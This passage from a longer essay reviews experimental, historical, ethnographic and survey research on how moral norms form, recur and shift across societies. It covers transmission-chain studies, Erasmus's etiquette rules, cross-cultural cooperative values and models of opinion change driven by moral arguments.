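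Partington and colleagues tested this on an imaginary island with two groups of creatures, the blue Hibbles and the yellow Glerks. In the first study, generation 1 read one of five texts saying that something was unsafe for Glerks, and why: purple berries are poisonous to Glerks, purple rivers freeze their blood, purple trees have weak branches, purple bushes hide snakes, or tigers live in the purple caves. Participants then imagined being a Glerk parent and wrote what they would tell their child about the island. They also rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), for example that it is forbidden for Glerks to eat purple berries, or that Glerks are punished for it. Each person in generation 2 read one message drawn at random from those generation 1 had written, and so on to generation 4. The researchers recruited 90 people per generation for each version, and a separate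 "generation 0" that read the original text and gave ratings without writing a message.

Over the generations, more messages gave only an instruction and fewer gave the reason for it. The average rating for "forbidden" rose from 3.48 in generation 0 to 4.32 in generation 4, and the rating for "punished" rose from 3.21 to 3.82. Participants also became less inclined to say that Glerks were allowed to do these things. Their belief that the actions were unsafe declined only slightly, although fewer of them had learned what the danger was.

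These changes are modest. The midpoint of the scale is 3.5, so generation 0 was already undecided about whether the action was forbidden, rather than confident that it was allowed. Generation 4 was only a little more inclined than not to expect punishment. But nobody in the chain had read anything about rules or punishments at the start, and the same thing happened with berries, rivers, trees, bushes and caves.

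Four further studies changed one element of the design at a time:

| What changed | What generation 1 read | Change in "forbidden" per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, for comparison | the action is unsafe for Glerks | +0.24 |
| Study 2: distaste, not danger | Glerks find purple berries icky | +0.64 |
| Study 3: another group's danger | the berries are poisonous to Hibbles | +0.63 |
| Study 4: a rule from the start | Glerks are not allowed to eat the berries | −0.21 |
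| Study 5: teaching a newcomer, not a child | the berries are unsafe for Glerks | +0.26 |

In the second study, advice about taste turned into a prohibition as it was passed on. The average rating for "unsafe" also rose, from 2.68 in generation 1 to 4.62 in generation 4, although nobody had told the first participants that the berries were harmful. This study gives the best evidence for how the effect works, because all three kinds of message remained fairly common and each participant read one at random. Those who read a bare "don't" rated the berries 1.25 points higher on "forbidden" than those who read a "don't" with a reason attached. Giving reasons therefore seems to slow the change from advice to rule.

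In the third study, transmission produced a norm that had no basis in the original facts. The berries were poisonous only to Hibbles, and the first participants, writing as Glerk parents, understood that this did not concern them. They rated "forbidden" for Glerks at 1.39. But some of them wrote messages that a reader could take as a warning to Glerks, and the share of bare instructions telling Glerks to avoid the berries rose from 9% to 44%. At the average rate of change, the rating for "forbidden" would have reached about 3.3 by generation 4, just below the midpoint. Few people passed on a rule against giving the berries to Hibbles, the only rule that the original facts would have supported.

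Saral, Singh and colleagues report something similar for practices. In a preregistered chain experiment on problem-solving, costly but ineffective solutions developed and persisted because people found them appealing.

The fourth study tested whether a rule turns back into advice. It mostly didn't, and the "forbidden" rating was still 4.93 in generation 4. But that rating had fallen, and the share of bare instructions fell from 91% to 63%. Many participants who had learned only that Glerks weren't allowed to eat the berries concluded that the berries must be unsafe, and passed this on as the explanation. So after a norm's original reason is lost, people may supply a new one, which could be unrelated to the original and much more recent than the norm.

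If there is an attractor, chains with different starting points should approach the same place, and comparing the first and fourth studies tests this roughly. Agreement that the action was forbidden rose to 4.32 in chains that started from a warning and fell to 4.93 in chains that started from a rule. If the ratings have a resting point, it probably lies between these two values, at moderate agreement. Partington and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and four generations are too few to tell whether the chains would have reached the same rating.

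In the fifth study, participants taught a Glerk who had just moved to the island. Ratings for "forbidden" and "punished" rose about as much as in the first study, but ratings for "allowed" and "permitted" did not fall significantly. This was the only case where part of the effect did not appear. Beyond these cases, the effect's limits are largely unknown. Partington and colleagues have not tested duties to help people, or actions that risk money or reputation. They expect that disagreement among peers, inconsistent messages or a speaker with little authority might stop a norm from forming.

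This is the best experimental support so far for the baseline proposal's premise that people transform values in shared directions. But the shared tendency was towards making things forbidden, whatever the things were. If Glerks had lived among harmless purple berries and poisonous green ones, the same biases would presumably have produced a rule against the green ones. An investigator who knew these biases perfectly could predict that a society will have more prohibitions than its dangers justify, and that people will often be unable to explain them. To predict what the society will prohibit, she would also need to know what its members had first warned each other about.

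Partington and colleagues stress that the biases need not be strong or innate, since weak tendencies add up over many rounds of teaching. This makes the explanation more plausible, because a slight preference for short messages is easy to believe. But it also means that a slight change in how people teach, such as a habit of always giving reasons, could add up in the same way and lead to different norms.

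### Which moral arguments change minds

People also acquire values through argument, and an experiment suggests that this process favours particular content. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, start from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few basic types. Liberals tend to care mainly about harm and fairness, while conservatives tend to give similar weight to these and to authority, loyalty and purity. If people respond only to arguments that appeal to something they already care about, arguments from harm and fairness should work on both groups, and arguments from the other three should work only on conservatives.

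The experiment supported this. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate* reports that 375 Americans stated their values and political views and took positions on nine issues, including military spending, health care and same-sex marriage. They then read short arguments that appealed either to care and fairness or to loyalty, authority and tradition. The first type moved both liberals and conservatives, but the second moved only conservatives. Participants' values were a better predictor than their political affiliation of which arguments worked on them.

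For the norm about lying, this would make the two switching rates unequal. Suppose that arguments for the liberal position usually appeal to fairness and arguments for the conservative one usually appeal to loyalty. More conservatives than liberals will then meet an argument that changes their minds, and opinion will drift toward the liberal position even if both sides argue equally often and equally well. Jansson and Strimling offer this to explain why moral opinion has become more liberal on many issues. The evidence for that trend comes from surveys rather than from this experiment.

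The explanation depends on which arguments happen to be available. People can appeal to fairness to oppose affirmative action as well as to support same-sex marriage. The experiment shows which types of argument move people, but the link between types of argument and positions comes from earlier studies of public debate. What liberal and conservative Americans have in common may come from human nature, but it may equally come from growing up in the same country. Participants also read arguments supplied by the experimenters and didn't pass them on, so we don't know what would happen to an appeal to fairness after four retellings.

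### How far the results reach

Most of these chains have only three or four people, which is enough to show which way a story or norm is changing but often not where it will settle. In the earlier example of the norm about lying, four rounds cover 87% of the distance to the resting point at the higher switching rates but only 15% at the lower ones, so an experimenter who stopped there might conclude that the slower norm was stable.

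The material is also artificial, which matters more for norms than for stories. Partington and colleagues invented the Glerks so that participants wouldn't bring in opinions about real groups, but this meant participants were judging what Glerks forbid rather than what is wrong. A person can easily infer that a fictional society has a rule against purple berries without disapproving of anyone who eats them. Real norms also involve anger, guilt and the risk of punishment, and the experiment gave participants no reason to expect any of these.

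Participants also couldn't ask "Why not?", as most children would. Stubbersfield notes that critics have long objected to the lack of conversation in chain experiments. Reading a reason made people less likely to infer a prohibition, so a few questions from the learner might have weakened the main effect considerably. Derex and colleagues accept that chains are unrealistic but argue that experiments, like models, are useful because they are simple. They also point to designs that add one complication at a time. In one, participants transmitted more when they learned from two different people than twice from the same person. If this holds for norms, an ordinary upbringing, with its many teachers, would preserve more and transform less than a chain does.

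The samples are a more serious problem for any claim about *shared* cognition. Partington and colleagues recruited 3,688 people, all in the United States. Stubbersfield finds that most cross-cultural studies of content biases also rely on participants from rich Western countries. The exceptions have had mixed results. People in France, Nepal and Gabon all remembered counterintuitive ideas better, such as a person who can walk through walls, but the disgust bias did not appear in India. No one appears to have repeated the Glerk studies outside the United States, so it is unknown whether their results would hold elsewhere.

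People who share a bias may still end up with different beliefs. *Cultural evolution of group identity* (2026) reports a chain experiment in which participants learned that they belonged to a "Green" or a "Blue" village and passed on figures about how common various traits were in each. Good traits survived transmission better when they described the participant's own village. Two real communities with this bias would each come to think well of themselves, and the bias they share would make their views of each other diverge.

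Finally, a chain can't show whether a bias is evolved or learned, since the prior it may converge to includes the effects of the learners' upbringing. An American adult has heard thousands of unexplained "don'ts" from parents and teachers, many of them backed by punishment, and could have learned from this alone that such a "don't" is usually a rule. Tests on young children would help, as Partington and colleagues suggest, but even toddlers have heard many "don'ts". Language models, which have no evolutionary history of avoiding predators or disease, show many of the same content biases when they summarise stories, so such biases can be learned from human writing.

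## What historical and ethnographic records show about recurring norms

Laboratory chains rarely include more than a hundred people, and many are much shorter, but some written records let researchers follow a set of rules for centuries. Other records describe hundreds of societies, many of which had little contact with one another. But researchers didn't control the conditions in these societies, so there are usually several possible reasons why a norm lasted or appeared in many places.

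### Sixteenth-century manners

In 1530 the scholar Erasmus of Rotterdam published a guide to good manners for boys, which went through 130 editions. Modern Church's *Are we civilised?* (2019) reprints a typical passage, in which a peasant wipes his nose on his cap and coat and a sausage maker on his arm, while a well-mannered boy uses a cloth and turns away. Digital History's *Private Life* lists other advice of the period, such as eating with three fingers rather than the whole hand and not blowing one's nose on the tablecloth. Parents today would still object to a child blowing his nose on the tablecloth, but they no longer teach children to eat with three fingers.

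In *On the Genealogy of Norms* (2002), the philosopher Shaun Nichols used Erasmus's rules to test whether emotion helps explain why some norms outlast others. People remember emotionally charged information better than neutral information, especially over long periods. More people should therefore remember a rule against something disgusting, and they can then enforce it and teach it.

As Morin describes the study, Nichols gave rules from several representative sections of the book to two groups of coders. One group used a checklist to judge whether the act each rule forbade could provoke "core disgust", the reaction to things like bodily fluids, which many psychologists think varies little between cultures. The other group judged whether each rule was still part of the etiquette they were used to. Most of the rules against disgusting acts had survived, and most of the others had not.

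Nichols was arguing against the sociologist Norbert Elias, whose history of manners attributes the rise of cleaner habits to Europeans becoming more easily disgusted. Nichols argued that people were as easily disgusted in 1530 as they are now, and that the stock of rules changed because people remembered the ones that disgust supported. Disgust would then be a factor of attraction, although the effect is closer to selection than to transformation. The study shows neutral rules dropping out, but it doesn't show anyone rewriting them to concern something disgusting.

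The long time span matters. Morin suspects that a survey a few years after publication would have found much less effect, because Erasmus's authority would still have carried weight. Local authority can have a strong influence for a time. In the English parish of Warbleton, 43% of babies born between 1570 and 1630 received names such as Kill-Sin and Fight-the-Good-Fight-of-Faith, apparently in large part because of the local minister's enthusiasm. The figure was under 4% among Puritans in East Anglia. Such names were unwieldy and easy to mock, and they didn't catch on in New England either. Morin argues that over many generations and places, the preferences of particular ministers cancel out, while a weak preference shared by nearly everyone has a consistent effect.

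Nichols's comparison has the advantage that all the rules come from one book, so they had the same famous author and readers. A rival explanation has to account for why the rules about disgusting acts survived better than the book's other rules.

Hygiene is a poor explanation of why the rules arose, even though disgusting things often carry disease. *Public Health and the Civilizing Process* reports Elias's finding that until the end of the eighteenth century, people hardly ever changed their manners for the sake of hygiene. When the etiquette books mentioned health at all, they usually warned readers not to damage it by being too polite. Hygiene could still explain part of the rules' survival, because Nichols's coders judged which rules were current around 2000, after more than a century of public health campaigns against spitting and similar habits.

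Class is another possible explanation. *An Unexpected Audience* (2012) argues that the guide sold so well because merchants saw manners as a way to emulate the ruling class without giving up what had made them rich. Elias also thought that court and city life made people more sensitive to one another because, as Folger Shakespeare Library's *Renaissance manners* explains, it brought together people of different social origins. This helps explain why people wanted rules, but an arbitrary rule marks rank as well as a rule about snot does, and perhaps better, because outsiders can't guess it. Class could explain Nichols's result only if the disgusting acts were also the ones people most associated with peasants and sausage makers, which is possible.

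Another possible explanation is that general norms replaced specific ones. In *The Decline in Shared Collective Conscience*, Abrutyn and Carter test Émile Durkheim's idea that norms become more general as a society grows more complex, and they find this shift in American etiquette manuals. Many of Erasmus's specific rules might have disappeared for that reason, whatever people felt about them. But this would explain the difference between the two groups of rules only if a general principle, such as consideration for others, were harder to apply to disgusting acts than to other acts.

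The coding also has a weakness, because both groups of coders were modern. If people learn to be disgusted by what their parents forbid, the acts that surviving rules forbid will seem more disgusting to modern coders because those rules survived, which is roughly what Elias would predict. The checklist reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Levy (2005), reviewing Nichols's book *Sentimental Rules*, objects that under the proposed mechanism, even a small advantage should spread a norm to nearly everyone very quickly. If so, almost all societies should have adopted the same norms about disgusting acts long ago. Yet relatively recent manuals still told polite readers to spit on the ground and blow their noses on their fingers.

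How quickly a norm spreads depends on the size of its advantage. Suppose 1% of families keep a rule, and the ratio of families who keep it to those who don't grows by 5% each generation. The rule takes about 188 generations, or 4,700 years, to reach 99%. If the ratio grows by 50%, it takes 23 generations, or less than 600 years. So a weak bias could still have been at work in Erasmus's time, but only if something had set the rules back within the previous few thousand years. That may have happened. First Things' *History of Disgust* quotes the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who criticises Elias for taking too short a view and points out that, until very recently, British sanitation was in many respects well behind Rome's. Sanitation isn't etiquette, but standards of cleanliness evidently fall as well as rise. If circumstances can reverse the effects of disgust for a thousand years, knowing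 what disgusts people doesn't tell us much about the norms of any particular century.

### Portraits, bleeding and cooties

Manners are an unclear test of cultural attraction because disgust, health and rank can all favour the same rules. Morin's study of gaze in portraits provides a clearer test because the direction of a sitter's gaze doesn't affect anyone's health.

*Revisiting the Renaissance gaze through the eyes of machine learning* analyses more than 2,000 digitised portraits and other works, using software that measures faces automatically. It confirms that Renaissance portraits shifted towards a direct gaze, but it also shows that the trend reversed after 1600. Human sensitivity to eyes presumably didn't change in 1600, so something else must have outweighed it. A researcher with records only up to that date would have concluded that portraiture was settling on the direct gaze. The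 analysis also found that the sitter's fame predicted how visible a portrait is in culture, while the direction of the gaze did not.

Portraits show a weaker tendency over a longer period. *A forward bias in human profile-oriented portraits* (Miton, Sperber and Hernik, 2020) covers 1,831 paintings by 582 European painters from the fifteenth to the twentieth century. People attend more to what is in front of someone than to what is behind, and painters tended to leave more space in front of a sitter in profile. Norms of composition also changed over these centuries, so both a cognitive bias and a changing convention shaped these paintings.

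Bloodletting shows that people can be drawn to a practice that harms them. For centuries it was one of the main treatments in Western medicine. Miton, Claidière and Mercier (2015), in *Universal cognitive mechanisms explain the cultural success of bloodletting*, consider three explanations: that it worked, that prestigious ancient physicians recommended it, and that human minds find it attractive. They searched the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies, and found bloodletting in many unrelated cultures, which used it for different complaints and in different ways. The prestige of Western physicians can't explain why cultures that didn't get the practice from the West have it. If bloodletting had worked, people would probably have come to use it for the complaints it helped. Miton and colleagues conclude that universal cognitive mechanisms make it appealing, possibly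 including disgust at something bad inside the body. Miton, who calls the practice inefficient and even dangerous, also studied it with transmission chains and models.

Morin describes another unpleasant case, the playground game in which a touch passes on an imaginary contamination. American children call it "cooties" and British children "the lurgi", and similar games exist in Madagascar, India and Japan. Children learn them from other children, with little help from adults. The population of children aged six to twelve is replaced about every six years, so a game that lasts sixty years has passed through about ten complete sets of players. In some versions, the players treat one or two children as the source of the contamination and shun them. Researchers agree that the game recurs but disagree about why. The anthropologist Lawrence Hirschfeld thinks it draws on the same mental mechanisms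 as race and caste prejudice, while the psychologist Jonathan Haidt attributes it to a link between disgust and moral judgment.

Practices that help no one are useful evidence of shared cognition because their benefits can't explain why they recur. Boats have similar hulls in many places partly because water is the same everywhere, so the similarity reveals little about the people who build them. When unrelated societies all adopt a treatment that makes patients worse, the similarity is much harder to explain without appealing to features that human minds share. The evidence for shared cognition is therefore clearest for some practices that few people would want in a standard for values, though whether harm disqualifies an attractor is an ethical question. There is much more evidence that values that help people live together recur, but it is harder to interpret.

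### Seven values in sixty societies

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) starts from the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. Game theory distinguishes several such problems, and each suggests a value. For example, two people who want the same field can avoid a fight if the newcomer gives way to whoever held it first, which suggests respect for property as a value. The theory predicts that people everywhere will regard seven kinds of cooperative behaviour as morally good.

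To test this, Curry and colleagues used a sample of 60 societies from the Human Relations Area Files, chosen to represent six regions of the world. The archive holds at least 1,200 pages on each society, and at least one professional ethnographer who knew the language lived there for more than a year. The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources dating from 1704 to 2009. Two of them read every paragraph, and a third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, read the 1,426 that seemed relevant. The three then discussed and settled all their disagreements. They ended up with 962 cases in which a paragraph presented one of the behaviours as good or bad.

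| Behaviour | Times presented as good | Times presented as bad | Societies with evidence that it is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | 214 | 0 | 47 (78%) |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 0 | 44 (73%) |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 0 | 43 (72%) |
| Being brave | 101 | 0 | 32 (53%) |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 0 | 35 (58%) |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 0 | 9 (15%) |
| Respecting property | 218 | 1 | 54 (90%) |

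The only exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, some of whom admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk described respecting property as good. All seven values were about equally common across regions.

This is strong evidence against the view that societies differ without limit in what they praise. None of the 60 societies appears to have condemned helping relatives or returning favours as such. But the coding rules made approval easy to find, because a bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval. An ethnographer's choice of "loyalty" over "clannishness" could therefore determine whether a passage was coded as approval. On the other hand, the coders often disagreed about whether a paragraph expressed approval at all, but one never found approval where another found disapproval.

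The low figure for fairness is mostly due to the method. Curry and colleagues counted only the division of a *disputed* resource as fairness, since praise for sharing in general could have been about helping kin, friends or the group. The third coder initially counted general sharing too, and agreement between coders on fairness was little better than chance. Societies with more paragraphs in the archive showed more of the seven values, so a missing value often means only that no ethnographer wrote about it.

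In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the search to 256 societies by replacing hand-coding with a computer program that counts words associated with each of the seven values. They checked the program against the earlier hand-coding and again found evidence of most of the values in most societies, across all regions, with minor differences between regions and between ways of making a living. These results make it less likely that the first 60 societies were unusual. However, the two studies aren't independent, because they share an archive, a theory and an author. Counting words is also a cruder way to detect approval than reading paragraphs.

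Neither study could discover an eighth value, because both looked only for the seven the theory predicts. *Morality through the lens of Confucian heritage countries* makes a similar criticism of moral psychology in general, arguing that researchers use theories to guide their search for common patterns and pay less attention to moral ideas specific to particular contexts. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* proposes starting instead from traditional societies' own lists of acts that bring divine punishment and seeing which categories emerge.

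In a comment published with Curry and colleagues' paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom gives examples of what such a search might find. People everywhere seem to care about sex and the treatment of corpses, and any community would hold a stranger to account for punching someone in the face. Bloom doubts that cooperation explains all of this. Curry and colleagues reply that corpses can spread disease, so disposing of them is a cooperative matter. They also argue that harm is wrong only when it is uncooperative, and give self-defence as an example of harm that isn't wrong. They accept that sexual morality still needs a better explanation. If Bloom is right, a baseline of seven cooperative values would leave out some of what people moralise most.

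### What a new society would invent

Singh's list of recurring traditions includes more than moral values. It is based on a thought experiment about a society that starts without any culture, an idea that goes back to the anthropologist Robin Fox, who imagined an "Experimental Eden" in 1971. In Singh's version, the society lives on a large, remote island, and anthropologists visit it after a thousand years. Fox expected that within a few generations of developing a language, such a society would have marriage, property, taboos, dancing, myths, initiation rites and ways to settle disputes.

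Singh calls traditions of this kind "super-attractors" and the whole set the "cultural manifold". Super-attractors differ from an attractor like the direct gaze in two ways. First, they are packages of parts that work together. In shamanism, for example, a specialist goes through a dramatic initiation, enters an altered state, claims contact with spirits and offers healing or divination. Second, they depend less on circumstances. The direct gaze requires a tradition of portraiture, lasting pigments and a society rich enough to support painters, but hero stories and marriage occur in both hunter-gatherer societies and industrial states. Super-attractors can still disappear. Shamanism and lullabies are vulnerable when a population collapses, and utopian communities have briefly done away with marriage.

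Researchers have explained some of these traditions as genetic adaptations, some as practices that benefit individuals or groups, and some as ideas that are easy to remember. Singh accepts that all of these probably contribute but gives most weight to subjective selection, in which people keep whatever seems to serve their goals. The process is subjective because human psychology sets the goals, such as soothing a baby or bringing rain, and because people judge success by their own impressions. They can usually tell which of two spears is better, but they have historically been slow to see the value of washing their hands. Bloodletting fits this account well, since many patients recover anyway and may credit the treatment.

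If Singh is right, the island would converge even if its people copied each other perfectly, as long as they had similar goals and were impressed by similar solutions. But the convergence would last only while people kept those goals and no other solution seemed to serve them better.

Most items on the list are also institutions rather than values. The theory predicts that the islanders will marry, but not how many spouses they may have. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* (Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin, 2021) reports that the Afar of Ethiopia value a form of polygamy with shared spouses that Western societies regard as a moral transgression. Both the Afar and Western societies have marriage, as the theory predicts. On Singh's account, every society would also have some institution of justice, but the theory doesn't predict what its judges would punish.

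### The same values in a different order

Suppose a woman has one job to fill, and her nephew and a better-qualified stranger apply. Hiring her nephew would help kin, but the stranger has the fairer claim. Knowing that her society values both helping kin and fairness doesn't help her decide. Even if all societies accepted exactly the seven values in the table, they could rank those values in 5,040 ways.

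Curry and colleagues couldn't measure such rankings, but they had the impression that these differed between societies. In some, family seemed to come before the group, and in others the reverse. Some had an overwhelming duty of revenge, while others gave more weight to keeping the peace within the group. In 18 further cases, the ethnographies described two of the seven values as in conflict, and half of these involved family and group. Views can also differ within a single tradition. The philosopher David Wong, in another comment on the paper, contrasts Confucius, who held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, with the later Confucian Xunzi, who held that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father.

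Other research also finds differences in emphasis. Bentahila and colleagues review studies based on moral foundations theory, which report that people in South, East and South-East Asia give more weight to loyalty and purity than people in Western countries do. In one of these studies, the researchers compare moral foundations to the sliders on an audio equaliser, which every culture has but sets at different levels. On this view, human nature supplies the foundations but not their relative weights, which someone choosing between the nephew and the stranger needs to know.

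People who share a value can also disagree about what it requires. Nearly all of the 60 societies respected property, but they varied considerably in who could own what, and Curry and colleagues include people owning "each other" among the variations. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban cite an experiment on fairness in which one player did three times as much work as the other. The player who had done more thought it fairer to split the money in proportion to work, while the other thought it fairer to split it equally, so each favored the split that paid them more. Societies also differ in who they think deserves moral concern. Levy recounts from Nichols's book that the Hopi knew birds feel pain but didn't think this was a reason not to hurt them.

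*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. The pattern of preferences across the dilemmas was the same in every country, but its strength varied substantially. People were less willing to accept a sacrifice in countries with low relational mobility, where it is hard to leave old relationships and form new ones. The direction of the judgments might therefore reflect shared cognition, while their strength depends partly on social conditions. A baseline would need to include both, since a policy that 80% of people accept differs from one that 55% accept.

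Barrett and colleagues (2016) found variation in how people treat a distinction that seems even more basic, between doing wrong on purpose and by accident. They compared eight small-scale societies with two Western ones. People in all ten took intentions and excuses into account to some degree, but how much varied greatly, as did the kinds of offence for which intentions mattered. The heavy emphasis on intentions in Western law and ethics may be a fairly recent cultural product.

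House and colleagues (2020) studied how children come to differ in generosity. In eight societies, adults' behaviour towards others followed what people in their own society judged to be right. Children everywhere became more responsive to new norms in middle childhood, and their generosity began to diverge between societies at about the same age. This is a serious problem for the baseline proposal, because a shared feature of human minds produces the variation. If children are built to learn and do what people around them approve of, then a new island society would have norms about generosity, but their content would depend on how the first islanders happened to behave.

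A baseline drawn from these shared norms could still flag a proposed set of values that treated loyalty to friends or care for one's own children as bad in itself, since those values would conflict with nearly everything in the record. But most real disputes about values are between options that are consistent with the record. Curry and colleagues suggest that a society's priorities depend on which kinds of cooperation its members need most. People who deal mainly with relatives and chiefs would put kinship and deference first, while people who deal with mobile strangers of equal status would care more about fairness. If so, there may be a different natural ranking of values for each way of life, and no single ranking for humanity as a whole.

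### Descent, contact and common problems

Even a value that was identical in every society need not come from shared cognition. Societies may have inherited it from common ancestors or borrowed it from each other. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton. If ten founding populations each passed on an admiration for bravery to six later societies, those sixty societies would count as only ten independent cases.

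Curry and colleagues used a sample designed to reduce this problem, but they acknowledge that the sample doesn't solve it. Contact is especially hard to rule out because their average source dates from 1961, by which time missionaries and colonial officials had reached most of the world. An ethnographer who arrived then and recorded a rule against stealing may have been recording an old local norm, a Christian commandment or both. Newer statistical methods can allow for some of this dependence, and Curry and colleagues recommend applying them to the roughly 200 well-documented societies in the archive.

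It is harder to tell whether norms recur because people face the same problems or because they have similar minds. People everywhere have helpless infants, limited food and neighbours who might attack. If nobody in a group repaid favours, its members would soon do few of them, whatever they found easy to remember. Two species with very different minds might therefore arrive at similar rules about reciprocity. The theory of morality as cooperation doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it counts evolved instincts, inventions and institutions as solutions. Bloom complains that the theory makes no specific claims about what is innate and what people learn.

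The difference between these explanations matters for the baseline proposal because a value that rests mainly on how people think should persist when circumstances change, while one that solves a practical problem may weaken once something else solves it. A duty of revenge, for example, might weaken when courts and police become reliable. An observer could easily mistake such a decline for interference with human nature.

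A better test would look for a moral tendency that appears in very different societies, along with independent evidence of its cause. One candidate is moral parochialism, the tendency to judge an act less wrong if it happened far away or long ago, or if an authority approved it. Earlier studies found it in several large Western societies and a number of small-scale ones. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* reports roughly equal levels in Los Angeles and Seoul, even though Americans tended to blame the wrongdoer's character and Koreans the situation. The tendency therefore doesn't seem to depend on one culture's way of explaining wrongdoing. But problems that all societies share could also explain it, since people everywhere have more to gain from opposing a wrong that might affect them than one far away or long ago.

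## Whether surveys show values moving in one direction

Etiquette books and ethnographies show which norms lasted or recurred, but they rarely record a norm while it is changing. Opinion surveys can track such changes because they ask new samples the same questions every few years. Pollsters have asked Americans about moral issues since the early 1970s, and the World Values Survey has covered a growing number of countries since 1981. Over that time, people in much of the world have become more accepting of divorce, premarital sex and homosexuality. Under the baseline proposal, this trend might be a return to values that suit human minds.

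### How arguments could move a society

Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling proposed moral argument theory in 2015. It tries to explain the trend by the difference between arguments that move nearly everyone and arguments that move only conservatives. Jansson and Strimling later tested this difference on Americans. In the theory, appeals to harm, fairness and liberty are "individualizing" arguments, the type that moves nearly everyone, and appeals to loyalty, authority or purity are "binding" arguments. Moral conservatives are defined as people who respond to both types, and moral liberals as everyone else.

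Each side of an issue can credibly use only certain arguments. Supporters of same-sex marriage usually appeal to fairness and liberty, and opponents to purity and authority. The opinion with better support from individualizing arguments, such as those about fairness and liberty, has the "argument advantage". Liberals who hear both sides tend to move towards that opinion. Conservatives find both types of argument persuasive, so they drift towards whichever opinion they hear defended more often, which is increasingly the one with the argument advantage as liberals adopt it. This can happen even if people don't base most of their opinions on arguments, as long as an argument occasionally changes someone's mind.

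Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, express this as a model. Let q be the share of liberals in the population, and let l and c be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the favoured opinion. Its share in the whole population is then

p = ql + (1 − q)c.

In each time step, a person has a small probability d of hearing somebody argue for an opinion. If she disagrees with it, she switches with probability s. The exception is a liberal who already holds the favoured opinion. She gives it up with a probability of only (1 − a)s, where a is the size of the argument advantage, from just above 0 to 1. The changes per step are

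change in l = ds[a(1 − l)p − (1 − a)(1 − q)(l − c)]

change in c = dsq(l − c).

As an invented example, suppose that half of each group holds the favoured opinion, and that d is 0.1, s is 0.5 and a is 0.4. Of 2,000 liberals, 1,000 support the opinion and 1,000 oppose it. A tenth of each side hear an argument, and half of those arguments are for the side the listener rejects. So 50 opponents hear a case for the opinion and 25 of them switch, while 50 supporters hear a case against it and 15 switch. The opinion gains ten people, or half a percentage point, which matches the formula (0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005). Among 2,000 conservatives, 25 switch in each direction, so c stays at 50%. From the next step on, they meet slightly more supporters than opponents, so c starts to rise too.

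To see where this leads, multiply the change in l by q and the change in c by 1 − q, and add them. The result simplifies to

change in p = dsaql(1 − p).

The favoured opinion gains support as long as some liberals hold it and somebody still rejects it, so it spreads until everyone holds it, conservatives included. Even a tiny advantage is enough for this to happen, but a bigger advantage or a larger share of liberals speeds it up.

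In the earlier example of the norm about lying, communities settled at a mixture because some learners came away with a norm their teacher didn't hold. Here, people switch only to an opinion that someone else already holds, so if l and c are both zero, they stay at zero however good the arguments are. The process is therefore cultural selection rather than transformation. Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues describe it in similar terms, as the "cultural evolutionary success" of some positions over others.

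### Thirty-three opinions in 94 societies

In 2019, Strimling and three colleagues compared the theory with 44 years of US polling and found that opinions with a larger argument advantage had gained support faster. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* explains that support for gay rights grew quickly because opponents relied on arguments about authority and purity. Opinion on euthanasia changed more slowly because both sides had strong arguments.

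Predicting a trend is harder than explaining one that has already happened. In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (2022), Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson made forecasts for 102 opinions before the next survey data came out. The 2021 survey covered 60 of them. The forecasts got the direction of change right for 68%, compared with 60% for forecasts that extended past trends. But their typical error (root mean square) was 5.4 percentage points, hardly better than the 5.7 points for a forecast of no change. The pandemic had forced a change of survey method, which cut the response rate from 60% to 17%, and the forecasts did worst on issues linked to the protests after George Floyd's murder and the attack on the US Capitol. Without those issues, they got the direction right for 76%, though the researchers had not planned this comparison.

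Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022), in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?*, found that American liberals who frequently discuss politics hold more liberal opinions than other liberals, while discussion makes little difference among conservatives. This fits the model, in which discussion with people of either side moves liberals in one direction and conservatives only towards the majority. Liberals with stronger views might also simply talk about politics more, but then one would expect conservatives who frequently discuss politics to be more conservative.

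In the most ambitious test, from 2025, Strimling and colleagues estimated how fast 33 moral opinions were spreading or declining worldwide. The opinions came from the World Values Survey, its European counterpart and the International Social Survey Programme, which together had tracked them in 94 societies. Separately, the researchers asked 965 people in the United States and Greece how well arguments of each type could support each side.

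They measured change in log odds per decade. The odds of an opinion are the number of people who hold it divided by the number who don't, and an increase of 0.65 in log odds multiplies the odds by 1.9. Some of the results were as follows:

| Opinion | Argument advantage | Change per decade (log odds) |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | +0.64 |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 0.47 | −0.24 |
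| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | +0.36 |
| Convicting the innocent is worse than freeing the guilty | 0.31 | −0.06 |
| Taking soft drugs can be justified | 0.23 | +0.53 |
| Parents beating children can be justified | −0.28 | +0.14 |
| People should follow traditional gender roles | −0.45 | −0.38 |

In the preregistered analyses, which left out societies with little press freedom, argument advantage correlated with opinion change at 0.87 for ten opinions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, and at 0.54 for fifteen from the Social Survey Programme. The second figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.83. Across all 33 opinions and all the societies, the correlation was 0.63.

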